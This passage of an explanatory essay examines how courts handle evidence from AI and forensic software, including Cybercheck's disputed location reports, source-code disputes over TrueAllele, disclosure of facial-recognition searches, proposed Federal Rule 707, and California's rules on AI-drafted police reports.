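A Canadian company, Global Intelligence, sold Cybercheck to American police as automated open-source intelligence, for as little as $309 a case. An investigator entered some details, and more than 700 algorithms supposedly searched public web sources to build a suspect's "cyber profile" from email addresses, phone numbers and aliases. Police then received a report saying when that profile had connected to a wireless network near the crime scene. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) reports that the company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that no person intervened between the request and the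 report.

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told Wired that an analyst can learn whether a device contacted a network only by intercepting the signal or getting access to the device or the network's logs. None of that information is public.

The weakness of Cybercheck's reports became clear in Akron, Ohio, where somebody shot and killed a small child on 2 August 2020. Phone records and a warrant to Google had failed to place the suspect, Phillip Mendoza, at the scene. Two years later, Cybercheck placed him there with "93.13 percent accuracy". His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report located Mendoza at the scene on 20 August, apparently because the police had typed in the wrong date. Cybercheck also produced a second report with the right date but the same networks, time of day and accuracy figure.

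The company stood by both reports and told Wired that it was not uncommon to find the same profile and device in one place on different dates. That is true of a home or workplace, but it does not explain why every detail matched to the minute. More likely, the date played no real part in the result. Malarcik found this without source code, using only the two reports and the date of the shooting.

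The accuracy figures also conflict with Mosher's testimony that only one of about 2,900 location searches had turned out wrong. If a rating of 93.13% meant a 93.13% chance of being right, 2,900 searches with that rating should have produced about 200 errors. Even at 97.25%, the rating in a Texas case, there should have been about 80. Either the percentages meant something else or the company was not finding its mistakes. Several police customers told Wired, or wrote in emails it obtained, that Cybercheck had given them information they found to be false or could not confirm.

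Defence lawyers could not check how Cybercheck reached its findings, because it kept no record of where it found its data, how it connected them or how it calculated its accuracy. Mosher said that storing everything the system searched would be unrealistic and that a skilled investigator could reproduce the results. But the system could at least have stored the pages it relied on and any that contradicted them. Missing records are a worse problem than trade secrecy, because a court can order a company to disclose its trade secrets but not records it never made.

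The missing sources frustrated police too. A sergeant in Illinois who was looking for an abducted girl received a report placing her in Oregon, but could not use it to get a search warrant because it came with no supporting evidence.

The results in court varied with the challenge.

| Case | Challenge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, Ohio | None to the use of Cybercheck | Juries convicted both, and an appeal court upheld the convictions |
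| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | Request for a reliability hearing | Prosecutors dropped the report two days before the hearing; he later pleaded guilty |
| Sergio Cerna, Texas | Reliability hearing | Prosecutors withdrew the report before the defence could question Mosher; a jury convicted Cerna |
| Unnamed defendant, Colorado | Investigation of Mosher's background | Canadian prosecutors contradicted his account of testifying as an expert; prosecutors dropped the charges |
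| Javion Rankin, Ohio | Demand for the software and data | The trial judge excluded the report; an appeal court reversed the order |

The reliability hearings in Ohio and Texas were Daubert hearings, in which a judge considers whether a method has been properly tested, how often it errs and whether other experts accept it. Wired found that the Texas hearing was the only such hearing held on Cybercheck by 2024, and prosecutors withdrew the report halfway through. New York courts mainly consider whether experts generally accept a method. A judge there barred Cybercheck in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to an NBC News report in the AI Incident Database.

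Rankin's case came closest to settling whether the defence could see the software. The trial judge ordered the State to provide the algorithms and all the data and methods behind the report. The State said it did not have the algorithms and could not get them. The judge then excluded the report, but she had also used Google to try to reproduce its results herself. In *State v. Rankin*, Judge Carr (2024) reversed the exclusion because a trial judge may not investigate the facts independently.

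The appeal court did not decide whether Cybercheck worked or whether Rankin should get the algorithms. Ohio's rules require the State to hand over what it has or can reasonably obtain, and require judges to choose the least severe penalty that will serve the purpose of disclosure. The trial judge therefore had to reconsider whether the State had the algorithms or could reasonably obtain them, and whether a less severe penalty would be enough. If courts treat a vendor's refusal as proof that its code is not reasonably available, prosecutors have little reason to buy tools from vendors who will disclose theirs.

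In 2024 the local sheriff's office confirmed that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath. Ohio's state investigation bureau said it would not sign another contract with the company. By then, county prosecutors had withdrawn Cybercheck reports in several murder cases.

Cybercheck's influence lasted longer in New York. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that state police cited a Cybercheck report in the 2023 complaint against Edward Holley over a murder 20 years earlier. Holley had long been a suspect, and the report was not the only basis for the case. His first trial ended without a verdict, and a second jury acquitted him on 18 March 2026, almost three years after his arrest. Jurors said the prosecution's case had "a lot of holes", according to *Not guilty verdict* (Nandy, 2026).

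### New Jersey: the code and the search

Prosecutors in Holley's case also used TrueAllele, a program that compares a suspect's DNA with a sample containing several people's DNA. *New York v Edward Holley*, a page by TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, states that the judge admitted this evidence without a hearing. A New Jersey appeal court had been more demanding in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case in which the defence wanted to read TrueAllele's source code before a hearing on the program's reliability.

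Cybergenetics argued that the code was a trade secret and that reading it was unnecessary because published studies had already tested the program. It also estimated that reading the roughly 170,000 lines would take more than eight years. The trial judge refused access, but the appeal court reversed that decision. It reasoned that a judge can't properly assess new software if only its owner can examine it, and that people connected with the company had taken part in many of the studies. Independent reviewers had also found faults in the code of other DNA programs.

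The court told judges deciding requests for source code to consider the expert support for the request, its specificity, ways to protect the company's property, and any other factors particular to the case. It did not give every defendant a right to the code. Pickett's experts could see the code under a protective order that forbade them to use it for any other purpose.

Not all courts elsewhere took the same approach. DiFiore (2022), in *People v. Wakefield*, upheld a New York judge's decision, after a hearing, to admit TrueAllele results even though the defence did not have the code. The New York court put more weight on the studies and on acceptance by other scientists. Both approaches are defensible for a program with many published tests, but the New York approach would work poorly for a new linkage tool because there might be no independent tests of it.

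*State v. Arteaga* (2023) concerned a lead from facial recognition software. After an armed robbery in New Jersey, police sent an image from surveillance video to the New York Police Department, whose search suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from photo arrays. The trial judge refused a defence request for information about the software, its error rates, the images, the database, the other candidates and the analyst who ran the search.

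The appeal court ordered disclosure, even though the jury would hear the witnesses' testimony and not the software's output. It reasoned that the search's reliability affected the whole identification because the search had led police to Arteaga. A high error rate could cast doubt on that identification, and one of the other candidates returned by the search could be the robber. His lawyers needed to see the information before anyone could tell whether it would help him.

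This reasoning answers the argument that a lead doesn't matter because prosecutors never show it to the jury. It would apply easily to a linkage tool that put Marsh on a list. The ruling sent Arteaga's case back to the trial court and required disclosure. It binds trial judges in New Jersey but not courts in other states. It also helps only defendants who know that a search took place, as Arteaga's lawyers did.

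### When nobody has to vouch for the machine

Most AI evidence in American federal courts comes in through an expert witness, according to *AI Takes the Stand*, an article by the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz. The judge must check that the expert relied on enough facts and used reliable methods, and the defence can question the expert.

A party could avoid the reliability standard for expert testimony by offering a machine's output without an expert. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 that would hold such output to the same standard, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The public could comment until February 2026. The rule would then usually need approval from the judiciary's committees and the Supreme Court, and Congress would have time to object, so it could not take effect before December 2027. It would apply to findings offered at trial, but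 not to leads that prosecutors keep out of the trial.

Federal judges also have new guidance in the 2025 edition of a reference manual they use for scientific evidence. Its *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) explains how machine learning works. This may help with the confusion that Jin and Salehi's interviewees described, though a guide can't supply test results that a vendor has withheld.

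Courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that it had been working. The change became notorious after the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers over shortfalls reported by its faulty Horizon accounting system. The managers had to cast doubt on the system, but the Post Office held most of the records they needed to do so. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption from January to April 2025.

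An AI system can work exactly as its designers intended and still give a wrong answer, as the German prototype did when it linked people to the wrong places. Any reform should therefore require prosecutors to show how often the system's answers are right, as well as prove that it was working.

### Keeping the first draft

AI can also enter a case through the police report. Some American officers use software that drafts a report from body-camera audio, and then edit the draft. If the software writes that a man "pushed past" an officer but the recording contains only a shout, the officer may leave the phrase in and later remember the event that way.

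California's Senate Bill 524, which passed in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, covers official police reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each report must disclose that AI was used and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail of who used the program and which recordings it worked from.

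A defence lawyer can then compare the recording, the draft and the final report to see whether "pushed past" came from the officer or the software, which would be impossible without the draft. The law requires only part of a version log, the first and last versions. It also provides that the draft is not the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't simply present a difference between the draft and the final report as the officer changing their story.

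Even if the draft is kept, the defendant's lawyer still has to obtain it from the prosecution. The law covers official reports, so an AI summary that an analyst reads but never turns into one may well fall outside it, even though that summary could be the reason officers went to the scene.

### What a defence expert needs

The cases suggest that an expert needs a fairly short list of things, several of which are ordinary records.

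| Item | What it lets the expert test |
|---|---|
| Tool, version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same software |
| Exact input, including edits to images | Whether someone entered the wrong date or altered a face |
| Full output, including rejected candidates and earlier runs | Whether the tool pointed to other people, or gave the same answer to a different question |
| Source records, including any that contradict the output | Whether the claim has a basis, and what the tool ignored |
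| Tests on similar material, and who carried them out | How often the tool errs in cases like this one |
| A chance to run the tool again | Whether the result changes when one assumption changes |
| Notes of what officers did next | Whether anyone found independent support before acting |
| Source code and bug reports | Whether a programming fault explains the result |

Source code comes last because the other items are often more informative and quicker to use. For a system that learns from data, an expert may learn little from the code without the trained model, and would learn more by running the tool on known cases. But if a vendor won't allow independent testing, as with Cybercheck, access to the code matters more.

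Vendors reasonably worry that a rival could copy software that took years to develop. Police worry that criminals will learn to avoid a tool, or that the source records will expose an informant or an uninvolved family. A full candidate list, for example, contains the faces of people who had nothing to do with the robbery.

These reasons justify controlling who sees the material, but they rarely justify withholding it from the defence's expert. A protective order like the one in *Pickett* deals with most of the commercial risk, and the prosecution can redact names that don't matter to the case. Error rates, version numbers and the input police entered would seldom help a competitor or a criminal.

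An output based on an informant's report is harder to contest. A judge can read the report in private and decide what the defence needs, but may not realise that a van sighting is useless because Marsh had already sold the van. The prosecution should therefore at least disclose what the output claimed about the defendant, in enough detail for him to answer it. If it can't do so safely, it can leave the output out of the trial. But if the output was the only reason for a stop or arrest, leaving it out is not enough, because the defendant still can't contest the grounds on which police acted. The judge should then consider excluding any evidence police found as a result.
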